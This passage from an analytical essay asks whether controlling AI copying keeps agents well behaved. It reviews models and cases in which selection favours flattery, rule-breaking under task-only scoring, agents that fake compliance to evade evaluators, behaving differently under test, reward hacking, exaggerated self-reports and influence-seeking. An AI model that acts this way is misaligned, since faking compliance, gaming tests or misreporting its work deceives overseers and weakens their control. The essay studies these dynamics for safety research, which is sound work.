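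The two sides agree about self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves, including by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing such agents. The two sides disagree about how close the ecosystem setting is. Rana and Singh proposed their thresholds because the distinction between the two settings would otherwise be hard to govern. The company's subagents illustrate the difficulty, because if some wording spreads by making agents start more subagents, nobody has selected it. Both settings can therefore exist within a single firm.

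### Traits that nobody aimed at

Charles Darwin knew that what breeders pick can differ from what they want, whereas the domestication argument assumes that the two are nearly the same. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) contrasts methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a chosen result, with "unconscious" selection, in which people keep the animals they like best. Darwin's example is that Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess kept separate flocks of Leicester sheep, both descended purely from the same breeder's stock. After more than fifty years the flocks looked like different varieties, which neither man had wanted or expected. Darwin adds that a breeder who keeps selecting for one feature will almost certainly change others, because parts of an animal tend to vary together.

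The same thing could happen to the company's agents. Suppose 20 of its 100 agents flatter users. Each week, managers keep the 50 agents with the best user ratings and copy each one once. Flattery raises ratings slightly, so 12 of the 20 flatterers are kept, compared with 38 of the other 80. The flatterers' share rises from 20 to 24 per cent in a week. If they keep the same relative advantage, they become the majority in the sixth week. The managers use ratings because they want satisfied users, but this also spreads flattery, which no one asked for.

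Boudry and Friederich come close to granting this point when they discuss culture. They write that when people copy songs, rituals or beliefs without much conscious thought, the process is relatively blind, and what spreads can work against people's interests, as addictions and superstitions do. A manager who reloads last week's memory file out of habit is copying in much the same way, so control over copying protects the company only to the extent that someone considers what the copying favours.

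Even without competitors, a developer could have ordinary reasons to keep an agent without asking whether it behaves well. The sales department likes agents that customers pay for. Customers grow attached to particular agents and object when those agents change. Staff prefer an agent whose quirks they know, because learning to work with a new one takes time.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o, long ChatGPT's default model for most users, shows how users' attachment to a model can influence whether a developer keeps it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The next day, Willison (2025) described in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* how unhappy many people were to lose it. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o,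 along with other legacy models* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's manner.

GPT-4o was known for a complacent, people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says it would remain available through the API, the interface that programmers use to build on OpenAI's models. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate the model for themselves.

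GPT-4o's appeal to its users kept it in ChatGPT for about six months after its developer first withdrew it. The users brought this about, and nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o did anything to help.

The case has obvious weaknesses as evidence about a developer without rivals. OpenAI had competitors, so unhappy subscribers could switch to one of them. A monopolist's subscribers could only complain or stop paying, though a monopolist also minds losing subscriptions. OpenAI also eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, as it had wanted to. And keeping an old model in service doesn't necessarily pass its traits on to new ones. Techzine reports OpenAI's view that improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had made the removal viable. If those improvements included the qualities that GPT-4o's admirers missed, the newer models kept part of what had made it popular.

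### When only the task counts

No staff could read the work of a hundred thousand agents, so the company would rely heavily on automated scoring. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) presents a mathematical model of what such scoring selects for. Agents in the model have a task to complete and a rule of conduct to follow, and the model covers only situations in which the two conflict. For example, someone asks an assistant for a document that it may have no right to share. The task action is to send the document, and the conduct action is to withhold it.

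In each generation, one of the two actions earns the reward, and it is the same action for every copy in a lineage. As in Lo and Zhao's model, only copies that took that action reproduce. Each of them leaves $m$ successors, which inherit $f$, the share of the lineage's copies that take the task action.

Suppose the task action earns the reward in 80 per cent of generations and the conduct action in the other 20 per cent. Each lineage starts with 1,000 copies, and $m$ is 2. The table compares four lineages over five generations. The task action earns the reward in four of those generations and the conduct action in one, and the order of the generations makes no difference.

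| Copies taking the task action | Chance that a given copy earns the reward | Copies after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 68% | 2,621 |
| 90% | 74% | 2,100 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A copy that always takes the task action earns the reward most often, 80 per cent of the time. A copy in the 80/20 lineage earns it with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. But a lineage in which every copy takes the task action dies out the first time the developer rewards conduct, which on average happens in the fifth generation. The 80/20 lineage multiplies by 1.6 in a task generation and by 0.4 in a conduct generation, so it sometimes shrinks but always recovers.

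Averaging over many possible histories hides this danger. After five generations, the lineage that always takes the task action has a 33 per cent chance of having 32,000 copies and otherwise has none. Its average is about 10,500 copies, more than twice that of the 80/20 lineage. But its chance of surviving keeps falling, to only about 1 per cent after 20 generations, and the average stays high because the few lineages that survive have so many copies.

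In general, if the task action earns the reward with probability $p$, the long-run growth rate of a lineage is

$$g(f) = \log m + p \log f + (1 - p)\log(1 - f).$$

This is highest when $f = p$, the same matching rule as in Lo and Zhao's model. If managers insist on the rule one time in five and otherwise copy rule-breaking agents whenever the job gets done, the model predicts agents that break the rule four times in five. The prediction is the same even if the company sincerely wants the rule kept, because the formula has no term for what the company wants.

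The result depends on all copies succeeding or failing together. If a different customer judged each copy independently, some copies would succeed in every generation, and always taking the task action would be best for the lineage as well. If copies are judged together in half of all generations and independently in the rest, the best share for the task action is 88 per cent. The company would face both kinds of judgment, since customers rate individual agents while a decision to withdraw a model affects every copy.

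Now suppose the company trains agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where software checks only whether they completed the task. The probability $p$ is then 1, and the growth rate becomes $\log m + \log f$, which keeps rising until $f = 1$. A lineage in which one copy in twenty respects the rule loses 5 per cent of its copies in each generation relative to a lineage that ignores it. After 100 generations it is less than 1 per cent as large. This happens whatever objectives the developer gave the agents, because only their actions determine which of them the software copies. The sandbox has no conduct generations to remove the lineage that ignores the rule, so the developer could mistake that lineage for its best one.

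This is the clearest challenge to the domestication argument, and it arises without any competitor. The company controls all the copying and wants well-behaved agents, but it still breeds agents that ignore conduct because the software it uses to choose among them measures something else. Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that a breeder who wants docile dogs should test for docility. A sole developer would at least have time to test its agents for conduct.

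Adding conduct to the score may not be enough to stop agents from breaking rules. Brennan and colleagues examine agents that give fixed weights to the task and to conduct. If the task has any weight, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh the rule. In their numerical example, people never reward breaking the rule when the importance of conduct is 2.5 on the model's scale. Yet even with the best-fitting weights, the agent breaks it more often than not once the value of the task exceeds 3.4.

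Agents can learn better conduct from people's responses, but later training can undo it. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that counts how often each action has earned the reward in each situation, starting each count at one, and chooses actions in proportion to the counts. After people have rewarded good conduct 100 times in a row, about 1 per cent of copies still break the rule. After 100 more rounds in a task-only sandbox, half of the copies do. An evaluator who checks one random copy per round would probably see a violation within the first 12 of these rounds. At the same starting rate, the company's hundred thousand agents would commit about 980 violations in the first round.

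How an agent remembers its training also matters. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict which action would earn the reward, then put them in the sandbox. Networks that kept rehearsing their whole history broke the rule about 12 per cent of the time after 21 rounds in each situation, while those that learned only from the newest example broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four rounds.

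In the model, agents cannot ask for clarification or defer to a person, and an agent that takes a wrong action leaves no successors. If agents that refuse a rewarded task could keep some of their copies, always following the rule might be the best policy even when people occasionally reward breaking it. Brennan and colleagues leave open whether language models would behave like their networks. They propose an experiment that would train a language model first on human judgments and then in a task-only sandbox, and also in the reverse order.

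## When imperfect evaluation favours evading oversight

In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent's reward depends on what it actually did. But real evaluators see only part of an agent's work and misjudge some of it, so an agent may leave more successors by appearing to behave well than by actually doing so. Punishing bad behaviour more harshly can make this worse.

### Four responses to a penalty

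Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model people who inspect AI agents and restrict the copying of any they judge to be self-directed, meaning that the agent puts everything into its own replication. Suppose managers at the company with a hundred thousand agents mostly copy whichever agents finish the most work. The company also wants agents to record their decisions and wait for approval before spending money, and it makes fewer copies of agents that seem not to. The model's four types would then look like this:

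- A self-directed agent ignores the rules and puts all its effort into finishing work. It leaves $m$ successors if nobody penalises it.
- A compliant agent follows the rules. This takes time, so it leaves a fraction $c$ fewer successors.
- A display agent ignores the rules but puts effort into looking compliant, which costs it a fraction $c_D$ of its successors.
- An escape agent replicates through channels that the company does not control, at a cost of $c_E$.

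Successors inherit their type unchanged. No agent has to understand the penalty or want to avoid it, because the model tracks only how many successors each type leaves.

Evaluators make mistakes with probability $\epsilon$, and any agent they classify as self-directed loses a fraction $\pi$ of its successors. They catch a self-directed agent with probability $1-\epsilon$ and wrongly penalise a compliant one with probability $\epsilon$. Lo and Zhao assume that display and escape agents avoid the penalty altogether. The four types therefore grow by these factors in each generation:

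$$g_S = m[1-(1-\epsilon)\pi], \qquad g_C = m(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi),$$

$$g_D = m(1-c_D), \qquad g_E = m(1-c_E).$$

Whichever type has the highest factor takes over. Compliance beats self-direction if

$$(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi) > 1-(1-\epsilon)\pi.$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives $\pi(1-2\epsilon+c\epsilon) > c$, so the penalty has a lower bound:

$$\pi > \pi_L = \frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\epsilon}.$$

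With perfect evaluators, this condition becomes $\pi > c$, so breaking the rules must lose an agent more successors than keeping them does. Evaluators' mistakes raise the bound because some rule-breakers go unpunished and some compliant agents lose successors anyway.

Compliance must also beat the cheaper form of evasion. If $c_{\min}$ is the smaller of $c_D$ and $c_E$, this requires $(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi) > 1-c_{\min}$, which gives an upper bound:

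$$\pi < \pi_U = \frac{c_{\min}-c}{\epsilon(1-c)}.$$

The upper bound on the penalty is the more surprising result. Evaluators sometimes penalise compliant agents by mistake, and a harsher penalty does those agents more harm. Display agents, which only appear to follow the rules, are never penalised. If the penalty is harsh enough, they leave more successors than compliant agents do.

In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces an agent's successors by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Compliant agents then leave the most successors only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A penalty of 0.1 is too weak to favour compliance, because self-directed agents leave $0.910m$ successors and compliant agents leave $0.891m$. At 0.3, compliant agents lead with $0.873m$, ahead of display agents with $0.850m$. At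 0.9, compliant agents leave $0.819m$, fewer than display agents, which again leave $0.850m$.

That last difference, though small, gives display agents an advantage of about 3.8 per cent per generation. If they start as 1 per cent of an otherwise compliant population, they become the majority in the 124th generation, a little over two years later if the company copies agents weekly. During that time, the evaluators would see almost no self-directed agents, because the penalty eliminates the ones that make no effort to look compliant.

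### Better evaluators or harsher penalties

The same formulas give the range of penalties that works at other error rates, with the three costs unchanged.

| Error rate | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.102 | No limit |
| 5% | 0.110 | No limit |
| 10% | 0.123 | 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.161 | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.190 | 0.222 |
| 30% | No penalty works | No penalty works |

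At an error rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.11 on the penalty. No penalty is too harsh in this case, because the maximum is 1, which means no successors. This remains true up to an error rate of about 5.6 per cent. Above that, the range narrows quickly and disappears at about 27 per cent.

Raising the penalty in response to display agents only helps them when the error rate is 10 per cent. If the error rate is halved and the penalty stays at 0.9, compliant agents leave more successors than display agents, $0.860m$ against $0.850m$. Accuracy therefore matters more than the size of the penalty, provided the penalty exceeds the lower bound.

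The range of penalties that favour compliance also widens as the gap between the cost of display and the cost of compliance grows, because the upper bound depends on that gap. Raising the cost of display from 15 to 20 per cent doubles the gap, which has the same effect on the upper bound as halving the error rate. If display costs no more than compliance, no penalty works, however accurate the evaluators are. At a 10 per cent error rate, display must cost slightly more than compliance, above about 11.1 per cent, before any penalty favours compliance.

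The company can also reduce the disadvantage of complying. If managers stop holding approval delays against an agent, $c$ might fall from 0.10 to 0.05, and every penalty above 0.062 would then work. A company with rivals might find it hard to accept these delays, so this is one way in which removing outside rivalry clearly helps.

The upper bound relies on the strong assumption that evaluators wrongly penalise one compliant agent in ten but never catch a display agent. This might be roughly true if selection has already fitted display agents to the evaluators' habits. But if evaluators caught even one display agent in twenty, selection would favour compliance at every penalty above 0.123 in the original example. Occasionally catching display agents therefore removes the danger of harsh penalties, at least for the values in this example.

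Nobody has measured these costs for real agents. Lo and Zhao describe the model's thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, and they leave out agents that reason strategically about their own survival. This part of the model covers only the period when people still control copying. It does show that a single owner with sincere intentions and full control over deployment can still select for false appearances, because display agents, unlike escape agents, can spread entirely through copies the company approves.

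### When AI systems design their successors

Each of Lo and Zhao's four types produces only its own type, but the company may let its agents design their own replacements. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. The program's code determines how likely it is to produce each possible successor, and people do not control these probabilities.

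A program can design a successor completely unlike itself. Harris therefore replaces the usual model of small, reversible mutations with an endlessly branching tree in which no program recurs. Average fitness need not rise in such a tree. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no better programs to select.

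What counts in the long run is a program's ability to found a successful lineage. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, starting from one unit. Its lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

when this limit exists. It equals the long-run geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each generation.

For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 2 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.5. If each lineage starts at one unit, A's is twice as large as B's after one generation, but after three generations B's has grown to 2.25 units and A's is still at 2. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B's descendants eventually make up nearly the whole population. A company that inspected only A and B, and not their descendants, would misjudge which program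 to worry about or keep.

A program's descendants can't have a higher exponent than the program itself, because its lineage includes theirs. Harris describes the result as winnowing. If every exponent exists, any branch with a lower exponent than the founder's shrinks towards a zero share of the population, even if it does well for a while.

Harris then adds a condition called $\eta$-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. A developer could do something similar by saving each version so that it can redeploy it unchanged. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach.

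To illustrate the proof with numbers, let $\eta$ be 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness be 2. The locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 together grow by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. The rest of the population grows by a factor of at most 1.9. This limit holds by definition for programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less. Fitter unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group, which leaves a factor of at most $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The locked group therefore takes over. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so nearly all programs end up with a fitness close to the maximum.

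Without locking, good designs can keep disappearing. Under a weaker condition, each program has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This puts a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall indefinitely. Keeping good versions is therefore attractive to a company that can measure what it wants, but less so if the measurement is wrong, because locking preserves whatever the company rewards.

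Harris applies the result to an AI whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it:

$$f = f_C + f_D.$$

Under $\eta$-locking with bounded fitness, both parts of fitness converge to their highest reachable values. If total fitness approaches its maximum, neither part can stay below its own maximum, because improving it would raise the total. Selection therefore favours programs that are both the most capable and the most deceptive.

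This can happen even if deception contributes little to fitness. Suppose the best possible capability adds 10 units of fitness and the best possible deception adds 1. A fully capable and fully deceptive program has a fitness of 11, compared with 10 for an equally capable honest one. As in the earlier example of weekly copying, a 10 per cent advantage would turn a rare type into the majority within 50 generations. Meanwhile, the company would see very capable agents and might conclude that its selection was working, which would be true as far as capability goes.

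The conclusion depends on capability and deception being independent. Harris assumes that a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor, and that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception. If the most deceptive programs could reach only 8 units of capability, their total would be 9 and the honest program would win with 10. The gap between $c_D$ and $c$ in Lo and Zhao's model matters for the same reason, since both results depend on whether an agent gains more from deceiving evaluators than it loses by doing so.

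High average fitness may also not be enough to ensure that people benefit. If people's expected benefit from an AI is a bounded, continuous function of its fitness, the benefit converges as fitness does. But if one bad program can cause an unlimited loss, even a tiny and shrinking number of such programs can outweigh the benefit from the rest. An evaluation that reports only on the average agent would not reveal this risk.

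### Objective criteria and their loopholes

As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks rather than by human judgment. If nobody's impression affects how many successors an AI leaves, it gains nothing by manipulating impressions. The company could, for instance, copy the agents whose software passes tests, regardless of how managers feel about them. This would remove only the selection for deceiving human evaluators. Harris acknowledges that it would not stop reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

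Researchers in digital evolution, who breed computer programs by mutation and selection, have long worked with objective scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 of them. One concerns GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and gives more offspring to programs that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

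Neither program deceived a person, but both did well for reasons that the researchers would have rejected. The researchers could fix these faults because the results were obviously absurd. If an agent completed its tasks but neglected something the company forgot to test, the fault would be harder to notice.

Faster improvement doesn't help either, because agents approach a wrong target just as quickly as the right one. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao show that the population can still recover if real success in the environment determines which agents reproduce, because a lineage that already behaves correctly gradually outgrows the misguided one.

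This recovery can take a long time. Suppose the best policy is to take some action 60 per cent of the time, but the evaluator guides agents towards 70 per cent. Once the misguided lineage has settled at 70 per cent, the correct lineage outgrows it by only about 2.3 per cent per generation on average. If the correct lineage starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs roughly 400 generations to match the misguided lineage in number. If a company used the same faulty evaluator to decide which agents to copy, the correct lineage would not recover, because the company would copy the misguided agents instead.

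Harris's remedy also conflicts with the result from Brennan and colleagues in the previous section. Their task-only sandbox used a purely objective criterion, and it produced agents that ignored the rules of conduct. Taking people out of the evaluation removes a reward for fooling them, but it may also remove the only reward for considerate or cautious behaviour, which is often hard to reduce to a test. Objective criteria work well for tasks such as writing a sorting program, but much less well for judging whether an agent should have asked before acting.

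### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Even an automated test can select for programs that behave differently while being tested. Charles Ofria discovered this with Avida, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs that perform certain tasks run faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations, separately from the benefit of performing tasks, so he planned to prevent any improvement in replication rates.

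According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Ofria made the system pause at every mutation and measure how fast the new organism replicated in a separate test environment. The system then deleted any organism that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as intended, but later began to rise.

The test environment always used the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. Ofria changed the test inputs to follow the same random distribution as the normal ones, so organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart.

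This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Some organisms now performed the helpful tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test by not performing it, and could then perform it later and replicate faster than its parent. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so one lucky pass could benefit all of an organism's unmutated copies. If every generation had faced a fresh test, a lineage with a 50 per cent chance each time would have passed ten in a row less than once in a thousand attempts.

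Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The penalty was still elimination, as it had been from the beginning, but the system now measured what organisms did in the environment where their behaviour mattered. The evaluators in Lo and Zhao's model fail to do this with display agents.

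Avida's organisms copy themselves, so those that replicate faster automatically leave more descendants, and Ofria's test only removed some of the organisms. But the company's agents mostly depend on people or approved software to copy them. An agent therefore benefits from behaving differently under test only if the hidden behaviour gets it copied more, for example because it finishes more work by skipping approvals. Agents that can start their own subagents are closer to Avida.

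*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* selected its stories because they were surprising, so they cannot show how often evolution defeats a test. It also gives no number of runs or generations for Ofria's experiment. But one clear case is enough to prove that selection can produce this behaviour in programs far too simple to plan or to understand that anyone is testing them.

### Simulated tests and evaluators

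*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines how the outcome changes with the quality of the test and the strength of selection. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, an alignment signal that determines how much it helps the AI on a test and a true value that represents the good or harm it does in the world. A belief with a positive signal and a negative value counts as deceptive, even though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

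In Eicher's simulations, AI models reproduce according to their test scores, and a parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the scores affect reproduction. A model's true value has no direct effect. The correlation $\rho$ between test score and true value represents how well the test identifies good models. Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting.

If signals and values follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

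$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

This is 25 per cent when the test is uninformative ($\rho = 0$), about 10 per cent at $\rho = 0.8$, and zero when the test is perfect. In the simplest version of the simulation, the share after selection was 34.7 per cent at $\rho = 0$ and zero at $\rho = 1$. An uninformative test makes things worse because it removes beliefs with negative signals, whether or not they are harmful, which leaves a larger share of harmful beliefs that score well.

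The strength of selection, $\beta$, mattered much less. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19.0 and 21.4 per cent across all the values of $\beta$ that Eicher tried in this version. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner. This agrees with Lo and Zhao's result about accuracy and severity, although the two models work differently and $\beta$ is not a penalty for misconduct.

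Later versions drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high signals and high values, neutral ones had low signals and slightly positive values, and deceptive ones had high signals and negative values. Deceptive beliefs made up 31.8 per cent of the final population when their cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, and 55.3 per cent when it supplied half.

The rise from 10 to 31.8 per cent compares two different measures. Eicher counts any belief with a positive signal and negative value as deceptive, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster also fit that description, so part of the 31.8 per cent may have been present at the start. The average true value of the final populations is easier to interpret. It fell to about zero when the three clusters were equally common, even though only one of them was harmful on average.

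Mutation gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, the average test score reached 0.962 with mutation, compared with 0.698 without it. But the average true value with mutation fell from -0.058 under weak selection to -0.083 under strong selection, so a developer who saw only the test scores would have mistakenly reported a large improvement.

Eicher then tried changing the evaluator during the simulation. The table gives the difference from a baseline with a fixed test and a fixed evaluator.

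| Change | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that adapt to target common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | -0.060 | No reduction reported |
| An evaluator whose test becomes better correlated with true value | -0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | -0.044 |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change | +0.122 | -0.087 |

Adaptive questions alone lowered true value (adjusted p = 0.017). The improving evaluator significantly reduced deception (p = 0.008), but the AI models also scored lower. Combining the two reduced deception and raised true value (both p < 0.001) without significantly lowering test scores.

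Eicher attributes the last result to the three changes compensating for one another's weaknesses. Mutation supplies new beliefs, adaptive questions select against common deceptive ones, and the better evaluator directs that selection at the right trait. This is plausible, but Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so mutation and a better evaluator might have been enough without adaptive questions. The simulations also treat beliefs as separate numbers and include no AI agents, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about any real company.

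The result for adaptive questions fits Ofria's experience. Changing the test inputs in Avida removed one way of passing, but replication rates still rose. Ofria eventually succeeded by measuring the trait directly, and results in Eicher's simulations improved most when the test became more closely related to true value. A company that only replaces its questions every month may not be addressing the main problem.

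### Whether deception presupposes selfishness

These cases bear on an objection from Boudry and Friederich, who expect human control over copying to keep AI domesticated. They consider a selfish, intelligent agent that works out what people select for and hides its motives. They agree that such an agent would try to subvert its domestication, but point out that its deceptive intentions "already seem to presuppose selfishness". The deception cannot explain how the agent became selfish, so the argument risks being circular.

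That is a good reply to an argument that starts with scheming agents, but selection can favour evasion without them. Ofria's organisms had no motives to hide. Variants that replicated quickly left more descendants, and the test eliminated only those that replicated quickly while being measured. Some organisms happened to behave differently under test, and their descendants inherited this. Lo and Zhao's display agents can spread in the same way, without any awareness of evaluators or wish to survive.

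The company's agents could follow a similar path. Suppose a sentence in an inherited memory file leads some of them to skip approvals, but only in kinds of work that evaluators rarely examine. They finish more jobs than compliant agents and receive fewer penalties than agents that skip approvals everywhere, so managers copy their memory files more often and the habit becomes common. None of these steps requires the agents to be selfish, so the argument is not circular.

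These agents wouldn't necessarily seek power. Selection favours a difference between the behaviour evaluators see and the behaviour they miss, and the missed behaviour could be anything that gets an agent copied more, including harmless shortcuts. This reply therefore doesn't resolve Boudry and Friederich's doubt about whether selection would produce a drive to dominate, but people can lose effective oversight of agents that have no such drive.

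Boudry and Friederich also argue that the process would be Darwinian only if deception built up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, and the designers failed to select effectively against it. They knew of no compelling reason to expect this. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce functional deception without intention. But he asks for evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones where selection takes place, and notes that AI laboratories respond to apparent deception by retraining their models.

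Avida partly meets this demand. The hidden trait was heritable, improved fitness in an environment whose designer, Ofria, was trying to remove it, and survived his first correction. But the third version of his test worked, which supports Boudry and Friederich's confidence that attentive designers can respond. They can respond in time only if they notice that something is wrong. Ofria had a separate, reliable record showing that replication rates were rising in the main environment. A company may have no equally good measure of whether its agents follow the rules when no one is checking.

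Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer AI models score better on alignment tests, which Boudry regards as domestication working properly. One would expect better scores if compliance were spreading, but also if display were spreading, as in Eicher's simulations, where scores rose while true value fell slightly. Retraining against detected deception has the same ambiguity, since it acts on what evaluators detect. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing how agents behave under evaluation with how their lineages behave in ordinary work.

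In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare controlling evolving AI to using antibiotics and write that any control that is not completely effective will select for ways around it. Lo and Zhao's formulas do not support so strong a claim. With a 10 per cent error rate and a penalty of 0.3, compliant agents still leave more successors than any of the three alternatives. Unlike bacteria, which cannot escape an antibiotic by becoming harmless, an agent can avoid most penalties by actually following the rules. Selection will tend to favour it for doing so as long as pretending is sufficiently more burdensome than complying.

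## When budgets and internal markets favour agents that gather resources

Following the rules helps an agent avoid penalties, but the agent also needs computing power, money and work to do. The company with a hundred thousand agents must divide a limited supply of these among them. If it gives more to agents with better past results, and agents can spend their budgets on running more copies of themselves, a larger budget means more copies. Agents then compete for budget even though they all belong to one owner.

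### Paying for output and paying for claims

Suppose the company sets each agent's computing power for next week in proportion to the work it credits to that agent this week, and that twice the computing power produces twice the work. One agent does 10 per cent more work than another with the same computing power and reports its work accurately. The other overstates its work by 15 per cent. If nobody checks, the exaggerating agent's budget grows relative to the better worker's by a factor of $1.15/1.10$ each week, or about 4.5 per cent. If they start with equal budgets, the exaggerating agent has more than twice the better worker's budget after 16 weeks. If the company corrects the reports, the better worker has more than twice the other's budget after eight weeks.

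Allocating budgets by results rewards output when the company can measure it without relying on the agent's own account, as with parcels delivered. When many agents contribute to one result and somebody has to decide whose contribution mattered, it is more likely to reward agents for what they say they contributed. Some budget rules reward spending itself. A department that will lose whatever it hasn't spent by December usually spends the remainder, and an agent under the same rule would benefit from running jobs that nobody needs.

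A company without rivals might still want an internal market because it saves money. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tested a simulated news market in which agents built on a small model paid for information as they needed it. The market achieved 82 per cent of the accuracy gain that a larger model offered, and running the agents cost about a twentieth as much. The assessor the market relied on nearly doubled the cost, from 0.054 to 0.102 cents per task. An owner seeking further savings would be tempted to assess less, which would also let agents begin to profit from exaggerated claims.

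Even honest bidding can reward skills other than doing the work well. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market in which agents bid for jobs and decided when to spend time on training. Most of the language models earned more than agents with fixed bidding rules, and their success depended on pricing and investment as well as competence at the task. If the company copied the highest earners from such a market, it would get agents that bid well but might not be the best at the work.

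### Influence-seeking patterns

Gathering resources can also help an agent do exactly what the company wants, which makes the habit harder to select against. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes patterns that seek to expand their own influence, such as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. A policy (a way of choosing actions) that understands its situation and seeks influence will score well in training, because that is how it gets influence.

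The argument is weakest on how often training would produce such policies, and Christiano admits that he does not know. Instrumental convergence suggests that many goals would produce them, whereas the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so a model might be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Later, if its understanding of the intended goal was still imperfect, a little more influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a slightly better understanding would. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite a concerted effort to avoid it.

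Little of this depends on rivalry between owners. According to the essay, the same basic problems would occur inside one laboratory if AI progressed fast enough. The trial and error could come from training a network or from engineers repeatedly adjusting an automated company. In the essay, rivalry helps explain why states don't stop the process, since those that slow down fall behind. But the essay also describes competition, along with deliberate suppression, as a possible check on influence-seekers, and a company with no rivals has no outside competition to provide that check.

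That leaves suppression, which Christiano thinks works only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seeker. Rewarding systems that seem nice can favour pretence, as with Lo and Zhao's display agents. If AI systems do the policing, they face the same pressure, because a larger budget gives a policing agent more influence too. The essay has no data, and its influence-seekers are sophisticated reasoners, so it supports an explanation based on instrumental reasoning more directly than one based on selection. Decades earlier, a much simpler program had shown that a rule could gain influence by claiming credit without reasoning about it.

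### The heuristic that credited itself

Eurisko was a program made of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that could create and revise other heuristics. *EURISKO* (Douglas Lenat, 1983) describes the program's work in several fields, including the design of fleets for a science-fiction war game. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Each heuristic had a score of up to 1,000, called Worth, that reflected how useful it had been. The program tended to run heuristics with higher scores, so those that had earned more credit had more influence on what it did.

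H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and colleagues examined it with some excitement but at first could not see what was so good about it. They eventually found that whenever the program made a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

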